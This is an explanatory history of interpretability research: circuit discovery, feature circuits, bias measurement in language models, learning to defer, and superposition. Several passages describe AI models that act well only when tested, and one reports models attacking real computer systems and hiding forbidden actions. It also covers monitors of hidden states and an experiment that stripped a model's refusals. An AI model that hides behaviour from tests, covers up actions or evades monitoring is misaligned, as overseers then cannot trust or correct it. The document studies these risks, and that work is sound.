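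Real patching found better circuits than EAP-IG in one task, where the model reads that Mary and John went to a shop and John gave a bottle of milk to someone, and should answer *Mary*. Scored with the task's own measure, circuits from both gradient methods levelled off at about 0.6, while circuits from real patching quickly passed 0.8. EAP-IG was also not consistently better than the other gradient method at estimating the size of each patching effect. Its ranking of edges agreed better with real patching only among the top 50 or so, but those edges matter most.

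Earlier studies judged automatic methods by how many components their circuits shared with circuits that people had found by hand. EAP did well on that test, although many of its circuits were unfaithful. A circuit can contain nearly all the right components and still be unfaithful because it lacks one essential edge.

Overlap can also mislead researchers when they compare tasks. The circuit for naming a country from its capital and the circuit for naming a category (diamonds are gems) had a node overlap of 0.58, meaning that 58% of the components found in at least one circuit were in both. The category circuit had a faithfulness of 0.61 on the capitals task, but the capitals circuit had a faithfulness of only 0.2 on the category task. No measure that gives one number for the pair can predict both results. Node overlap and faithfulness correlated at 0.86 across all pairs of tasks, but mainly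 because pairs that share almost nothing or almost everything are easy to predict.

A circuit can be faithful, matching the model's score, and still leave out components that push against the right answer. On the category task, EAP-IG with the general loss found a fully faithful circuit of 2,000 edges, better than either circuit from real patching. The researchers suspected that it did so well because it missed such components, but they had no practical way to test whether the circuit was complete.

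Researchers have since used EAP-IG outside the study of language. *Addressing the Reasoning Gap* (2026), for example, uses it to locate the part of a model responsible for a behaviour, as a step in editing the model's knowledge.

### A common benchmark

By 2025 researchers had many methods for finding circuits but few fair comparisons between them. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and Wiegreffe, 2025), which Hanna also worked on, introduced the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, which covers four tasks and five models. One track tests methods for finding circuits, and the other tests methods for finding where a hidden state encodes a causal variable, such as the carried digit in an arithmetic problem.

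Attribution methods and learned masks did best at finding circuits. The best method for finding causal variables was one that trains on labelled examples of them. Features from sparse autoencoders, which many researchers had adopted because neurons seemed too hard to interpret, were no better than individual neurons.

The 2025 BlackboxNLP workshop ran a competition on the benchmark. The organisers scored circuits by the area under the faithfulness curve across many sizes, so entrants could not choose only the size that scored best (*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*, 2025). Combining several methods worked well, as did filtering out components whose effects were unstable.

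### From heads to features

The greater-than circuit was unusually easy to interpret. Most attention heads and neurons respond to several unrelated things. In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2025) argue that this makes circuits built from these components unsuitable for many applications. They instead build circuits from features, each of which should correspond to something a person can name.

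Hanna worked on such circuits as an Anthropic research fellow in Berkeley from March to September 2025. Anthropic had just published *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), which traced feature circuits in its own model, Claude 3.5 Haiku. Outsiders could not apply the method to their own models until May, when Hanna and Mateusz Piotrowski, another fellow, released a free library for doing so. Anthropic credits the two as the library's developers, with Emmanuel Ameisen and Jack Lindsey as mentors.

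The library, which Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025), in *circuit-tracer*, describe, relies on transcoders. A transcoder is a relative of the sparse autoencoder that imitates a feed-forward block. It takes the block's input *h* and computes

*z* = *f*(*W*₁*h* + *b*₁), then *h̃*′ = *W*₂*z* + *b*₂

where *h̃*′ is its prediction of the block's output. The function *f* allows no negative values, and training keeps most entries of *z* at zero. Each entry is a feature, and there are often 32 times as many as there are numbers in *h*. For GPT-2 small, that would be 24,576 features per layer. To work out what a feature represents, people look at the texts that activate it most. One feature in Google's Gemma-2, for example, seems to respond at the end of plural subjects.

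The idea came from *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024), which two AI safety funders supported. Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic added a way to calculate the edges exactly. They hold the attention weights and a few other quantities at their values from the actual run, which makes the input to each feature a sum of contributions from earlier features and words. This avoids estimating the edges from a slope that might be flat.

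A user can start from a prompt such as *Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of*. The library draws a graph of the features behind the most likely next words, and the user removes weak connections and groups features that seem to have the same function. The user can then change a feature's value and check whether the prediction changes as expected from the graph. The library works on models of up to 14 billion parameters, while earlier public tools were limited to 2 billion. The website Neuronpedia lets people use the library without writing code. In 2026, Neuronpedia reported that it now supports another kind of transcoder, trained by researchers at Meta.

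Because the attention weights are fixed, the graph cannot show why a head attended where it did. In the greater-than circuit, this would leave out how the seven heads find the start year. Transcoders are also imperfect, so the library puts the difference between a block's true output and the transcoder's prediction into "error nodes", which affect the answer but have no interpretation. When much of the answer depends on them, the graph may miss the mechanism altogether.

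### Planning and sentence structure

Hanna and Ameisen used these circuits to test whether language models plan ahead without writing the plan down. In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026), they gave five models from Alibaba's Qwen-3 family prompts such as *Someone who handles financial records is*. The model has to write *a* or *an* before *accountant*, so it must already have chosen the noun one word early. Only models with at least 14 billion parameters did this consistently.

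Earlier researchers had mostly shown that they could read future words from a model's hidden states. Hanna and Ameisen counted a model as planning only if a feature for the later word affected what the model wrote, since a model might hold that information without using it. They distinguished forward planning, where such a feature leads the model to produce the word, from backward planning, where it also shapes the words that come before it. Both improved with model size, but forward planning developed sooner.

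Planning one word ahead falls far short of hidden scheming. But researchers at Anthropic had seen longer-range planning in Claude Haiku, and the study at least offers a way to test such claims on models that anyone can download.

The other study, in linguistics, is Hanna and Aaron Mueller's *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (2024). It takes up an old dispute among psychologists about whether people reading an ambiguous sentence keep one interpretation in mind or several, and whether they repair a wrong one or start again. For example, *The guitarist knew the song* could be a complete sentence, or it could continue with *was too long*, which makes *the song* the subject of a new clause instead of the object of *knew*.

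Hanna and Mueller used sparse autoencoders to find the features that determine which continuation a model prefers. Most active features fitted one reading of a sentence, but some fitted the other, which suggests that the model gives some weight to both. Many features concerned grammar, and others reflected shortcuts unrelated to it.

### Linguists and safety researchers with the same tools

The two groups had different reasons for looking inside models. ELLIS's *Michael Hanna* describes a doctorate about whether transformers process language as people do. Redwood wanted to know whether people can trust what a system will do. Both needed to know which parts of a network cause its behaviour, and linguists had already learned that probes alone could not show this. The greater-than paper cites the 2018 agreement experiment and DiffMask, both partly from Amsterdam, as earlier attempts to go beyond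 probes.

Linguists have long worked with pairs of sentences that differ in one respect, such as those beginning *The key on the cabinet* and *The keys on the cabinet*. Patching also requires such pairs, so the tasks were easy to share, and researchers reused the agreement sentences from earlier tests of recurrent networks as test cases for circuits.

AI safety funding then helped pay for work in a linguistics institute. An OpenAI fellowship for research on controlling superhuman AI partly supported Hanna during the EAP-IG project, which also had an alignment grant from Open Philanthropy. Hanna also received more conventional funding, a Google fellowship in language processing, in October 2025.

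Amsterdam researchers got path patching from safety researchers and passed the faithfulness tests and circuit-tracer back to them. BlackboxNLP, whose organisers had not mentioned safety in 2019, published the circuit-tracer paper in 2025. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) has authors from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Apollo Research alongside academics from Harvard and MIT.

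### Whether circuits help safety

A circuit can explain why a model makes a mistake and where else it is likely to make it. Testing GPT-2's answers alone could reveal that it gets backwards year spans wrong. Tracing the circuit also shows that the same components produce the right and wrong answers, so disabling them to fix the error would break the correct behaviour too. Anthropic hopes circuits will similarly help with problems that are hard to see from outside, such as written reasoning that differs from what the model actually does. The 2026 experiment that removed a Llama model's refusals by resetting 1% of its weights is evidence that locating a behaviour can give control over it, which can be used for good or harm.

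Most of the evidence, though, comes from tasks chosen because they are easy. Each of the six tasks in the EAP-IG study involves predicting the next word, and each normal prompt is paired with an altered one that leads to a different answer. It is hard to say what the altered prompt would be for an agent that quietly weakens a security check during a day of programming. The small size of the models studied is less of a concern, since Curt Tigges, Hanna and colleagues found in 2024 that circuit analyses hold up fairly consistently across training and scale, though only on simple tasks.

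Circuit-tracer doesn't need pairs of prompts, but each of its graphs covers only one prompt. In 2025, a person needed a few hours to understand such a graph, even for a prompt of a few dozen words. A model's written reasoning can run to thousands of words, and a graph of one sentence may not apply to the next.

The performance a circuit leaves unexplained matters more for safety than for linguistics. A linguist may accept a circuit that recovers 89% of performance, since the rest is probably detail. But researchers measure faithfulness on a set of test prompts, and a component that acts only on a rare trigger does nothing on those prompts. The method would leave that component out and the circuit would still score highly, so a faithful circuit for ordinary behaviour is poor evidence that a model has no hidden behaviour.

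Hanna is also critical, writing in *Fellowship Proposal* that most studies need a custom setup and that even the most robust techniques are "brittle and difficult to use", so people fall back on less reliable ones. Circuit-tracer made the technique easier to use but did not remove the error nodes.

### Anthropic changes its priorities

On 3 December 2026, the team that had mentored Hanna announced that it had moved away from trying to explain neural networks completely and, over the previous year, had turned towards research likely to help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months (Lindsey, 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*).

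Part of the reason is that models have become harder to supervise by reading what they write. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is less useful for monitoring than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Lindsey argues that this makes it more urgent to improve and deploy monitors that inspect a model's hidden states. Anthropic also has incidents to investigate, because its models and others have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up actions they were not allowed to take. To find out why, investigators want to know what a model was representing when it acted, and they cannot wait for a complete theory.

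Google DeepMind's team had made a similar change a year earlier. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, by Nanda, Lewis Smith and colleagues in December 2025, describes a move from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems that bear directly on making advanced AI go well. Nanda had introduced edge attribution patching less than three years before that paper.

One of the newer tools does not use circuits. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train one copy of a language model to describe a hidden state in words and another to rebuild the hidden state from that description. They train the two copies together to make the rebuilt state close to the original. Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, its auditors used the method to find cases where the model treated a situation as a test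 without saying so.

An auditor can read such a description in seconds, which nobody can do with a circuit. But the training rewards accurate reconstruction rather than faithful description, so a text could read well and still be wrong about what the model computed. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore checked their main cases with other methods.

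## Measuring bias and deferring to people, 2022–2025

Hanna also helped apply circuit-finding methods to gender stereotypes in GPT-2. That project grew out of research by Oskar van der Wal, a doctoral student of Willem Zuidema and Katrin Schulz at the ILLC, on how language models become biased and how to measure that bias. At the Informatics Institute, Rajeev Verma and Eric Nalisnick studied how an AI system should decide when to hand a case to a person. The research council NWO funded both lines of work through separate grants, outside the large programmes.

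### How a model learns a stereotype

For *The Birth of Bias*, van der Wal, Jumelet and colleagues (2022) trained their own model so they could watch a bias develop from the start. The model was an LSTM, the type of recurrent network used in the 2018 agreement experiment, trained on about 90 million words of English Wikipedia. They trained it three times from different random starting points, with 40 passes through the text each time, and saved copies along the way.

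They began with the embeddings, the vectors that the model looks up for each word before it processes a sentence. For each saved copy, they trained a linear probe to tell female words from male ones, using 82 pairs such as *son* and *daughter*. The probe was right about 85% of the time after one pass through the text and 93% after three. A probe that used only one number from each vector did no better than chance early on, but reached about 90% after four passes. The researchers called this number the gender unit.

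They divided the process into three phases. In the formation phase, roughly the first 30% of the first pass, the most informative unit kept changing. In the consolidation phase, the model settled on its final gender unit and gradually reorganised the embeddings around it. In the specialisation phase, which began after about three passes, it mainly strengthened the signal. The gender unit mostly separated female words from all others, while the information that marks male words was spread over the rest of the vector. This fits a common pattern in English, where the male form is the default and the female form needs a marker.

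A model has to distinguish *he* from *she*, but it has no such reason to put *nurse* on the female side. To measure this kind of bias, the researchers took 54 occupations and calculated how far each one's embedding lies along the gender direction. They then checked whether the same bias appeared when the model processed whole sentences. For an occupation *o*, they averaged the following difference over 276 sentence templates *t*:

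similarity(*t*(*o*), *t*(*man*)) − similarity(*t*(*o*), *t*(*woman*))

One template compares *A janitor is playing the guitar* with one version of the sentence about a man and another about a woman. The similarity is the cosine between the model's final hidden states for each pair of sentences. After training, the two measures of bias had a correlation of about 0.6 across occupations. Van der Wal's doctoral thesis, *Taking a Step Back* (2026), gives a rank correlation of 0.48.

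Some stereotypes formed sooner than others. *Nurse*, which occurs 783 times in the training text, became associated with women earlier than *receptionist*, which occurs 66 times. By the end of the consolidation phase, the embedding bias correlated at about 0.4 with the share of men and women in each US occupation, although the model was not trained on those statistics.

The researchers then tried to remove the bias by finding the gender direction, subtracting it from every embedding with the same formula as amnesic probing, and repeating this up to ten times. On the fully trained model, three rounds removed most of the bias in the sentence test and barely affected the model's predictions. Removal worked less well on the copy saved after one pass, when gender information was less concentrated.

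A single round greatly reduced the female bias of words such as *nurse* in the embeddings but increased the average male bias of words such as *engineer*. In the sentence test, it reduced male bias more than female bias, which the researchers could not explain. A developer who checked only the overall average could therefore miss a new bias against one group.

The study covers one small model and one language, and uses a binary view of gender. In the thesis, van der Wal repeated some of the experiments on two kinds of transformer, but left open whether the findings hold for transformers in general.

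The same approach might show how a model learns to behave well only when someone is testing it, because a developer could easily save copies during training and a probe doesn't rely on the model's answers. But the researchers had 82 pairs of words known to differ in gender, and nobody has an equally reliable list of inputs that a model does and does not treat as tests. Another reason for caution is that embeddings correlated only moderately with behaviour even for gender, which is probably one of the easiest concepts to find.

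### Testing the tests

The sentence test is one of many ways to measure bias, and these often give conflicting results. *Undesirable Biases in NLP* (van der Wal, Bachmann and colleagues, 2022) proposed borrowing from psychometrics, the branch of psychology that measures traits nobody can observe directly, such as intelligence. Psychologists treat an IQ test as an imperfect way to estimate intelligence. They have made progress without agreeing on one definition of it, and the Amsterdam group thought that bias researchers could do the same if they stated their assumptions.

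A good measure must be reliable, meaning its scores reflect real differences rather than random error. Researchers can check this by retraining a model from another random starting point, rewording the prompts, or comparing scores on one half of the questions with scores on the other. Earlier studies found that gender-bias scores for BERT varied considerably between random starting points. The measure may be unreliable, or the models may have learned different biases, and researchers cannot tell which from a low consistency score alone.

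A measure must also be valid, meaning it measures what its designers intend. It should agree with other measures of the same bias and with harm in actual use, and it should not mainly track something else, such as how good the model is at language.

The group illustrates that last problem with small models. Suppose a test asks a model which of two sentences is more likely, one with a stereotype or one without. A small model may not understand the instruction and may answer at random, in which case it picks the stereotype half the time, as an unbiased model would.

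Some made-up numbers show the size of the effect. Let *q* be the share of questions a model understands, and let *s* be how often it picks the stereotype when it does understand. If it otherwise guesses, its expected score is

*qs* + 0.5(1 − *q*)

Suppose two models are equally biased, with *s* = 0.7. A large one that understands every question scores 0.70, and a small one that understands a fifth of them scores 0.54. A developer might choose the small model because it looks much fairer. Van der Wal and colleagues recommend also measuring a model's general ability and checking how it affects the bias score. In this example, if the developer used neutral questions in the same format to find that *q* is 0.2 for the small model, they could calculate *s* = 0.5 + 0.04/0.2 = 0.7.

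Some of the same researchers later turned to the individual questions. Bachmann, van der Wal and colleagues (2024), in *fl-IRT-ing with Psychometrics to Improve NLP Bias Measurement*, applied item response theory, which estimates the properties of each question together with the trait of whoever answers it. In a common version of the theory, the chance that a model with bias *θ* gives the stereotyped answer is

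1 / (1 + exp(−*a*(*θ* − *b*)))

where *b* is the level of bias at which the model gives that answer half the time, and *a* is how sharply the question separates more biased models from less biased ones. A question with *a* close to zero gets similar answers from every model, so its designers should rewrite or drop it.

Van der Wal's thesis also tests validity in a realistic setting, through a pilot study in which experts judged how language models responded to clinical notes about patients of different racial and ethnic backgrounds. Explicit stereotypes were rare. The models more often left something out, reasoned badly or got facts wrong in ways that interacted with the patient's background. The models' rankings on standard benchmarks only partly matched the experts' rankings, though the sample was small. In the University of Amsterdam's *Can we stop ChatGPT from spreading bias* (2026),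 van der Wal similarly criticised tests that look for statements such as "The Dutch are stingy" and miss subtler bias.

Psychometrics offers less protection against a model that recognises tests. Such a model could give neutral answers to every benchmark, however researchers worded the questions. The benchmarks would then be consistent and agree with one another but still be wrong. The Amsterdam group discussed a related problem, that two measures may agree because they use similar methods rather than because they measure the same thing. Here the shared method would be the test itself, and only evidence from ordinary use or from inside the model could expose the error.

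Item response theory could help in some cases. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, a forum post from outside Amsterdam, points out that it is surprising for a model to fail easy questions but pass much harder ones, even if its total score is ordinary. This pattern might reveal a model that deliberately gets some questions wrong, but a model that behaves well on every test item would not show it.

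Van der Wal recognises a milder form of the problem. Developers add system prompts, refusal rules and further training to make models behave better. When bias scores improve, it is often unclear whether the bias is gone or only harder to see. The bias may return in long conversations or when someone gets around the safeguards. He therefore recommends testing models under many conditions and wants researchers to have access to their weights. By the time he finished the thesis, he was working in Brussels at the AI Office, the European Commission body that supervises general-purpose models under the AI Act.

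### Retraining the heads behind a bias

Master's students Abhijith Chintam and Rahel Beloch worked with Zuidema, Hanna and van der Wal on *Identifying and Adapting Transformer-Components Responsible for Gender Bias* (2023). They looked for the parts of GPT-2 small that produce gender stereotypes, so that they could change only those parts.

The prompts were phrases such as *The nurse said that*, which GPT-2 tends to continue with *she*, and *The doctor said that*, which it tends to continue with *he*. Combining 299 professions with 17 templates gave 5,083 prompts. Each had an altered version that replaced the profession with a word of the opposite gender to the stereotype, so *nurse* became *man* and *doctor* became *woman*. The researchers compared three ways of finding the attention heads that matter.

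Causal mediation analysis, which Jesse Vig and colleagues had applied to gender bias in 2020, tests one head at a time. It patches in the head's output from the altered prompt and measures the change in

*b* = *p*(pronoun against the stereotype) / *p*(stereotyped pronoun)

The effect of a head is the average of *b*_after/*b*_before − 1. If GPT-2 gives *he* a probability of 0.1 and *she* 0.4 after the prompt about the nurse, *b* is 0.25. If replacing one head's output changes these to 0.15 and 0.3, *b* rises to 0.5 and the effect is 1. The researchers kept the ten heads with the largest effects. The method's weakness is that it scores each head separately, although heads may work together.

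The second method, an automated circuit search called ACDC, tests the connections between components and discards those it can replace without much change in the result. It gives the most detail but takes by far the most computation.

The researchers developed the third method, DiffMask+, from the differentiable masking of De Cao and colleagues. It learns a mask value *m_i* for each of the 144 heads and replaces the head's output *h_i* with

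(1 − *m_i*) *h_i* + *m_i* *h̃_i*

where *h̃_i* is the head's output on the altered prompt. Training rewards a mask that reverses the preference for the stereotyped pronoun, uses about ten heads and changes the model's other predictions as little as possible. The original DiffMask produced a separate mask for each input, but this version learns one mask for the whole dataset, because the researchers needed a single set of heads to retrain.

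All three methods chose heads mostly in the last four layers, and five heads appeared in every set. Vig and colleagues had found heads in the middle layers, probably because they used sentences in which the model has to work out whom a pronoun refers to. The location of "gender bias" in a model therefore depends on which kind of bias researchers test.

The researchers then trained only the chosen heads of GPT-2 further, using natural sentences with equal numbers of male and female pronouns. They compared this with retraining the whole model, ten random heads or the last four attention layers. In the table, the three bias scores give the share of cases in which the model prefers the stereotyped version, so 0.50 means no preference. Higher perplexity is worse, and the grammar score is the share of sentence pairs in which the model prefers the correct sentence.

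| Parts retrained | CrowS-Pairs bias | WinoBias bias | Professions bias | Perplexity | Grammar |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original GPT-2) | 0.58 | 0.63 | 0.84 | 23.69 | 0.80 |
| Whole model | 0.59 | 0.60 | 0.82 | 34.16 | 0.77 |
| Ten random heads | 0.58 | 0.61 | 0.83 | 27.72 | 0.77 |
| Last four attention layers | 0.58 | 0.60 | 0.81 | 26.67 | 0.77 |
| Heads from mediation analysis | 0.56 | 0.62 | 0.82 | 27.62 | 0.77 |
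| Heads from DiffMask+ | 0.55 | 0.62 | 0.81 | 27.84 | 0.78 |

The DiffMask+ heads gave the best result on CrowS-Pairs, a set of paired sentences about a range of gender stereotypes, reducing GPT-2's preference for the stereotype from eight percentage points to five. However, on the profession prompts used to find the heads, the model still preferred the stereotype 81% of the time.

Retraining the DiffMask+ heads raised perplexity by 17.5%, a loss of language ability that Chintam and colleagues generously describe as minimal. Retraining the whole model raised perplexity by 44%, but retraining the last four attention layers raised it by only 12.6%, and did as well as the DiffMask+ heads on the profession prompts and better on WinoBias. The main evidence for choosing heads carefully is therefore the CrowS-Pairs result. The paper also reports identical scores on all seven measures for the heads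 chosen by ACDC and those chosen by mediation analysis. The two methods chose different sets of heads, so this may be a reporting error.

Van der Wal later tried the approach on two Dutch versions of GPT-2. In the smaller one, retraining the heads chosen by mediation analysis lowered the bias on translated profession prompts from 0.80 to 0.60, but retraining random heads lowered it to 0.59. This suggests that gender information can be spread widely enough for retraining other heads to work just as well. In the medium-sized model, retraining the chosen heads worked better, lowering the bias to 0.68 compared with 0.77 for random heads, but it also raised perplexity by about 5%.

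Fairness researchers often compare how a system treats different groups without looking inside it. This study used their benchmarks to judge success but found which components to target by intervening on the model, much as Hanna had done for the year spans. Stereotypes suit that method because changing one word produces the altered prompt. A different set of components came out best on each benchmark, and mechanistic interpretability could not settle which benchmark matters most. The researchers attribute the differences to the benchmarks defining bias in different ways, and they call for more varied datasets.

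Like other circuit searches, the method would miss behaviour that does not appear on its prompts. To study a model that hides its bias during tests, researchers would need pairs of prompts that differ only in whether the model treats them as a test. They could then look for the heads that carry that difference. But retraining those heads might not be enough, because models can sometimes reroute a computation around a disabled component, as van der Wal notes.

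### When to hand a case to a person

Another way to handle an unreliable model is to let a person take over. A system can do this whenever its own confidence is low, but the person may be no better at that case. Learning to defer also accounts for how likely the person is to be right, so the model can be trained to focus on cases the person finds hard and leave others to the person.

Training needs examples with an input *x*, the correct answer *y* and the expert's answer *m*. The system learns a classifier *h*, which gives an answer, and a rule *r*, which is 1 if the expert should decide and 0 if not. The joint objective is to minimise the average of

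(1 − *r*(*x*)) · [*h*(*x*) ≠ *y*] + *r*(*x*) · [*m* ≠ *y*]

where each square bracket is 1 if the statement inside is true and 0 otherwise. The system pays for the classifier's mistakes when it keeps a case and for the expert's mistakes when it defers. The best rule is to defer whenever the expert is at least as likely to be right as the classifier.

Because this objective jumps between 0 and 1, ordinary training cannot minimise it directly. In 2020, Hussein Mozannar and David Sontag proposed a smooth substitute that treats deferral as one more class. A network gives a score *g* to each class and to deferral, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one. The loss on each example is

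−log *p_y* − [*m* = *y*] log *p*_defer

so training always raises the probability of the correct class, and also raises the probability of deferral if the expert was right.

Verma and Nalisnick (2022), in *Calibrated Learning to Defer with One-vs-All Classifiers*, found that this method could make good decisions but give absurd estimates of the expert's reliability. Suppose the expert is right with probability *q* on a certain kind of case. On average, the loss gives the classes a total weight of 1 and deferral a weight of *q*. The best probability of deferral is therefore *q*/(1 + *q*), and anyone who wants to recover *q* has to calculate

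*q* = *p*_defer / (1 − *p*_defer)

If the expert is right 70% of the time, *p*_defer should be 0.7/1.7, or about 0.41, and the formula gives back 0.7. Even for a perfect expert, *p*_defer should be only 0.5, but the softmax allows higher values. If the network gives deferral a probability of 0.6, the expert's estimated chance of being right is 0.6/0.4 = 1.5, or 150%.

Verma and Nalisnick trained such a system on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, with a simulated expert who was right 75% of the time on five classes and 20% on the others. For 39.4% of the test images, the system's estimate of the probability that the expert was right was above 1. Capping these estimates at 1 makes them valid probabilities, but the system then treats a fallible expert as certain to be right.

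Their remedy, one-versus-all training, replaces the single choice among all the options with a separate yes-or-no question for each. One question is whether the expert is right, and the estimate is

*q* = 1 / (1 + exp(−*g*_defer))

A score of 0.85 gives a probability of 0.70, a score of 5 gives 0.993, and no score gives more than 1. Training lowers log(1 + exp(−*g*_defer)) when the expert was right and log(1 + exp(*g*_defer)) when the expert was wrong. The system still defers when *g*_defer is at least as high as every class score. Verma and Nalisnick proved that, with unlimited data and a flexible enough model, their loss leads to the same optimal decisions as the original objective. However, the class probabilities no longer add up to one.

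On CIFAR-10, the average gap between the estimated and actual reliability of the expert fell from 7.58 percentage points to 3.01. In a test with seven types of skin lesion, the expert was a second network that received extra information about the patients. The distance between the estimated and true distributions of its errors was 8.02 with the new method and 26.72 with the old one. The new system was also more accurate than four alternatives on hate speech and galaxy images, and about as accurate as the best of them on skin lesions.

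Those estimates matter because a doctor who sees that a system rates a colleague's chance of being right at 100% may stop checking. The experiments used simulated experts, though, whose reliability stayed constant. A real doctor may be tired or change a correct diagnosis after seeing the system's advice. Verma and Nalisnick also warn that one-versus-all training might do worse when data are scarce or some classes are very rare.

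The paper opens with the claim that learning to defer "has the potential to make AI systems safer", which is plausible for a skin-lesion classifier. But if a model behaves well only when tested, its deferral rule is also suspect. The rule could be perfectly calibrated on the test set and the model could stop deferring afterwards. Developers could train a separate network to decide when to defer, but they would need examples of the bad behaviour with correct answers.

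The objective also causes a problem once a model outperforms its overseers. If the model is right 95% of the time on every kind of case and the expert is right 80% of the time, the best rule under this objective is never to defer, even when a mistake would be irreversible. A developer could penalize the model's mistakes more than the expert's, but would have to decide how much more.

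## Superposition and adversarial robustness, 2024–2026

While he was organising the university's safety group, Bereska wrote a long review with Gavves, *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024). They argue that understanding how AI systems work inside is critical for keeping them aligned, and could help prevent catastrophe as systems become more powerful and harder to understand. They say the field aims to specify a network's whole computation, perhaps as explicitly as pseudocode.

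The review groups the safety benefits of interpretability under understanding, control and alignment. Researchers might find out whether a model simulates agents with harmful goals, or what it represents even when people have no matching concept. They might also strengthen a model's internal representation of honesty. The review names two main risks. Knowing how a network works could help developers build more capable ones, and people could use the same knowledge for good or harm, as with the later experiment that removed a Llama model's refusals.

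The review urged researchers to clarify their concepts, set standards and extend their methods to larger models. They have since done much to extend their methods, but the original ambition of complete understanding has become less central. In 2025 Sharkey and colleagues wrote that the field must solve many open problems before it can deliver many of its benefits. In their November 2026 survey, Barez and colleagues treat complete understanding as one of six research directions and ask whether understanding models makes them safer. The risks they list include false confidence from a partial or wrong explanation, and spending money and effort that could have gone to other safety work.

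Superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons, is one reason networks have proved so hard to understand completely. A network is usually thought to store each feature as a direction in the space of its hidden states. A space of 768 dimensions can hold only 768 mutually perpendicular directions, but vastly more that are nearly perpendicular. Features that share the space interfere with one another, but this does little damage when few are active at once.

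### How a sparse autoencoder works

A sparse autoencoder tries to undo this packing. It takes a hidden state *x* of *N* numbers and computes a longer list *z* of *D* numbers, one for each feature in its dictionary:

*z* = ReLU(*Wx* + *b*), then *x*′ = *W*ᵀ*z*

Each row of *W* is the direction of one feature, ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and *x*′ is the attempt to rebuild *x*. Training minimises

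‖*x* − *x*′‖² + *λ* Σ |*z_i*|

The first term penalises poor reconstruction. The second penalises each activation in proportion to its size, so a feature stays active only if it improves the reconstruction enough to outweigh the penalty. Some versions replace this penalty by keeping only the *k* largest activations.

A layer with two neurons can represent a dictionary of four features, whose directions are right (1, 0), up (0, 1), left (−1, 0) and down (0, −1), provided that opposites are never active together. With *b* = 0, the hidden state (0, −3) gives *z* = (0, 0, 0, 3), so only "down" is active, and three times (0, −1) reconstructs the state exactly. If "up" and "down" were both active at 3, they would cancel out and the hidden state would contain no information about either.

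Nobody knows the true features of a trained network, so it is hard to tell whether a dictionary is right. Some entries never become active, some duplicate others, and a larger dictionary may split one feature into several. Two autoencoders that start from different random numbers can also learn different features. More worryingly, the survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that autoencoders whose directions had barely moved from their random starting point scored nearly as well as fully trained ones on several common tests.

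### From activations to a number of features

Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, used sparse autoencoders to measure how much superposition a layer contains. Gavves and Reza Samavi of Toronto Metropolitan University supervised the work. The method runs many inputs through the network and adds up each feature's activation. Feature *i*'s share of the total is

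*p_i* = (total activation of feature *i*) / (total activation of all features)

These shares add up to one, so they form a probability distribution. Its entropy measures how evenly the features share the activation:

*H* = −Σ *p_i* ln *p_i*

The effective number of features, *F* = *e*^*H*, is the number of equally active features that would have the same entropy, *H*. Dividing *F* by the number of neurons, *N*, gives the compression ratio, *ψ* = *F*/*N*. The researchers count a ratio above 1 as superposition.

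The table applies this to the example with four features and two neurons.

| Shares of total activation | Entropy *H* | Effective features *F* | Ratio *ψ* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25%, 25%, 25%, 25% | 1.39 | 4.00 | 2.00 |
| 40%, 30%, 20%, 10% | 1.28 | 3.60 | 1.80 |
| 97%, 1%, 1%, 1% | 0.17 | 1.18 | 0.59 |

The measure improves on simple counting because a feature that is hardly ever active adds little to the result. The researchers also describe *F* as the fewest neurons that could hold the features without interference, but the last row shows that this can't be literally true. Its four directions share two neurons exactly as in the first row, yet the ratio is well below 1. The measure would also give a ratio of 2 to a layer that stores only two ordinary quantities, if each can be positive or negative, because the autoencoder needs a separate feature for each sign.

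### Tests of the measure

The first test used toy models, small artificial networks whose features are known. Bereska and colleagues trained 100 of them to compress 20 features into five neurons and varied how often each feature was absent. They calculated reference values from the networks' weights and compared them with estimates based only on the activations of a sparse autoencoder. The correlation was 0.94. An older measure, based on the size of the weights, failed when they applied it to the autoencoder.

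The result depends on the autoencoder's settings. In a network with 64 hidden neurons, the estimated feature count *F* levelled off as the dictionary grew if the penalty *λ* was at least 0.1. With *λ* at 0.01, *F* kept growing because the autoencoder kept splitting features. With *λ* at 10, the penalty suppressed the features altogether. The researchers therefore recommend comparing networks under identical settings and not treating *F* as a literal count.

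They then tried it on several kinds of network:

- In transformers that reverse short sequences, the count settled at about 12. When the researchers forced the network into fewer than 12 dimensions, performance fell and then collapsed, and the ratio never went above 1. They suggest that such tasks keep most features active all the time, so the network can't tolerate interference.
- Dropout, which switches off random neurons during training, reduced the count by up to half. The network may be storing each feature in several neurons as a backup, which leaves room for fewer features.
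- In a network learning to add numbers modulo 53, the count fell sharply when the network stopped merely memorising answers and began to get new sums right. This was a single training run.
- In Pythia-70M, a small language model, the count peaked in an early feed-forward block. The paper gives both 5,600 and 10,000 effective features for this block, which has 512 outputs, so the ratio is either about 11 or about 20.

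These results are plausible, but only the toy models had known values to compare with. The researchers call the rest exploratory.

### Superposition as a cause of adversarial examples

The changes that turn an input into an adversarial example can be too small for a person to notice. In 2022 Nelson Elhage and colleagues at Anthropic suggested that superposition might be the reason they still fool a network. If *v_j* is the direction of feature *j* and *a_j* is its true strength, a later layer that looks for the feature reads

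*a_j* + Σ *a_i* (*v_i* · *v_j*), summed over the other features *i*

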